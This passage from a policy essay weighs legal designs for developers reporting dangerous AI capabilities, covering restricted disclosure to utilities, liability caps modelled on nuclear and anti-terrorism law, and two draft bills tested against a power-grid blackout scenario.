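The plan does not name utilities among the regular recipients. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* handles this better, because its defenders can include whoever runs the threatened systems. Kolt and colleagues would have developers describe their models' architecture and training data to officials, but *Coordinated Disclosure* would leave these details out because thieves could use them to build competing systems. The power-grid report could omit them, since officials and utilities don't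 need to know how the model was built to fix the breakers.

*Coordinated Disclosure* mentions the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams already use to show how far recipients may share a document. The developer's full attack could be labelled "red", for named people only. The repair instructions could be "amber", so a utility could pass them to the staff and contractors who needed them. Other developers could receive a "green" notice that such an attack was possible, and the public summary would be "clear".

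Secrecy should also end by default. The law could require a public summary once most affected utilities had made their repairs or after 90 days, whichever came first. The summary would name the developer and the model, describe the capability in general terms, and give the dates the company discovered and reported it. The method could stay secret for longer.

Officials who want to delay the summary should have to persuade a reviewer outside the agency that received the report. The agency may have ignored a warning or approved the model itself, so it should not be the only judge of whether publication is dangerous. The reviewer could be another department's inspector general or a small panel with security clearances, and would have ten days to decide. If the reviewer did not decide in time, the agency would have to publish the summary.

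A ban on using secrecy to hide wrongdoing, like the one in the classification order, is hard to enforce because someone must prove why an official wanted to hide the information. The law could instead list facts that nobody may withhold beyond the first delay, such as whether the company met its deadline, whether it completed the promised repairs and how long the agency took to respond. The law should also require prompt notice to anyone whose systems a model had entered.

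### Who pays for a catastrophe?

None of these rules helps victims if the harm costs more than the developer owns. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act limits the industry's liability for a nuclear accident but requires it to have money ready for victims.

Since January 2024, the operator of a large reactor has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed. With more than 90 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16 billion.

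The insurance also covers suppliers and others who may share the blame, so victims don't need to work out which company's insurer should pay. In the most serious accidents, the operator gives up many of its usual defences, and victims can win without proving carelessness.

Nobody has a firm duty to pay for losses above the limit. The act commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, which could mean charging the industry more or using taxpayers' money. A future Congress could also decide to pay less than the full amount. No accident covered by the act has yet caused losses above the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, far less than the current first layer.

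In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose capping AI developers' liability if a federal body certifies their safety practices and documentation. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the harm an accident can do. They also note that nuclear operators remain responsible when poor security lets someone else cause damage, and argue that AI developers should be similarly responsible for misuse of their models.

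A shared fund could give AI developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose each of six companies carries $500 million of insurance and promises to pay up to $1 billion after any member's accident. Victims of one accident would have up to $6.5 billion available, and each company could lose up to $1 billion if a rival had an accident. But insurers know far more about nuclear reactors than about AI catastrophes, and the same flaw might affect all six companies at once.

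The SAFETY Act of 2002 instead caps how much a company can owe. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that fear of lawsuits would not stop companies from selling anti-terrorism products. A seller can ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to approve a product, such as a bomb detector or a security service. If terrorists attack and the approved product fails, the seller owes no more than the insurance that DHS required it to carry.

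The act sets no standard amount of insurance. DHS decides how much each seller needs, and may not require so much that the cost unreasonably distorts the product's price. DHS reads the act as allowing claims only against the seller, not its suppliers or customers. Victims cannot get punitive damages, and the act creates no fund for losses above the limit.

Products that pass a stricter review get a stronger defence, which can defeat a claim altogether. The seller loses that defence if it committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave DHS information about the product. An AI law could similarly withdraw protection from a developer that misled officials about its tests.

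The SAFETY Act itself would rarely help an AI developer. A tool designed to detect attacks on power grids might qualify, but a general-purpose model probably would not. The act's liability limits also apply only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred.

### Who can make these promises?

The developer needs to know whether the official offering a deal has the power to deliver it. Only Congress could provide the whole package.

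| Source of the promise | What it can give | What it cannot give |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | Restraint over its own penalties; confidentiality that existing law allows | Protection from states or victims, unless Congress has authorised it |
| Congress | A use restriction in federal and state courts; immunity; a FOIA exemption; a compensation fund | Secrecy or immunity that violates the Constitution |
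| A state | Relief from its own penalties and tort claims; an exemption from its open-records law | Protection from federal agencies or other states' laws |
| A contract with an agency | Written limits on how the agency shares and uses a report; settlement of particular government claims | A new FOIA exemption, or limits on victims who did not sign |

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests starting with contracts, which would not require new legislation. DHS already signs agreements that specify how it will protect and use information from companies. The power-grid developer could negotiate limits on who saw its report, but DHS could not promise that the families would never obtain the developer's own copy.

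Governments and companies have adopted only parts of these designs. The Frontier Model Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Their agreement resembles the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear.

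In Europe, some companies now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). This gives them one main recipient, as a coordinator would, but the duty still covers incidents rather than dangerous capabilities. In the United States, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents in October 2026. Hoefer describes these practices as voluntary.

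A bill introduced in the House on 25 June comes closer to a duty to report findings. It would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). No government appears to have started the safe-harbor pilots that GovAI recommended that month.

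### Two drafts for the power-grid case

Suppose Congress is choosing between two bills. Both give AI developers 72 hours to report a hazard, penalise concealment heavily and require a public summary within 90 days. The first keeps the report out of court and stops regulators from using it as evidence. The second bars every lawsuit and penalty over a hazard the developer reported on time.

Suppose concealment again raises the developer's penalty from 40 to 100, on top of damages of 60. With the original 20% chance of discovery, a developer that stays silent pays an average of 32 under either bill.

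Suppose the first bill leaves a 25% chance that others can prove the case without the report. A developer that reports then expects to pay 25% of 100, or 25. The developer reports, and it still has reason to spend 18 on a change in training that would prevent the hazard, because 18 is less than 25. Under the second bill, a developer that reports pays nothing, so it reports but has no legal reason to pay for the change.

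The second bill does better when a hazard is very hard to discover. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, silence costs the developer 8, so it stays silent under the first bill and reports under the second. The first bill works only if the chance is above about 16%, so it also needs government testing and whistleblower protection.

Suppose the developer reports the dangerous capability and later releases the model. One utility puts off its repairs, and a year after the report a criminal uses the model to cause a blackout.

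| Time | Bill that protects the report | Bill that bars all suits |
|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of the finding | The coordinator learns of the model and the attack | The same |
| Within the next few days | The software's maker and the utilities learn what to repair | The same |
| Within 90 days | The public learns the developer's name, the model and the general capability | The same |
| After the blackout | The families can demand test logs and question engineers about the decision to release the model | The families have no suit against the developer in which to demand its records |
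| When the bills arrive | The developer pays if the families prove negligence; the utility may owe a share | The families, their insurers and perhaps taxpayers bear the developer's share |

The families might still sue the utility under the second bill if Congress protected only the developer. The utility could then have to pay for a danger the developer created, even if the utility's own delay was a small part of the cause.

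The first bill doesn't guarantee full compensation either. If the blackout causes $10 billion of damage and the developer can pay only $4 billion, the families will recover at most 40 cents on the dollar from the developer. The $6.5 billion shared fund described above could cover the remaining $6 billion. Congress could attach the same fund to the second bill, but the families would then be left with $3.5 billion in uncompensated losses. The developer would also have little reason to prevent the next blackout unless its contributions to the fund rose after an accident.
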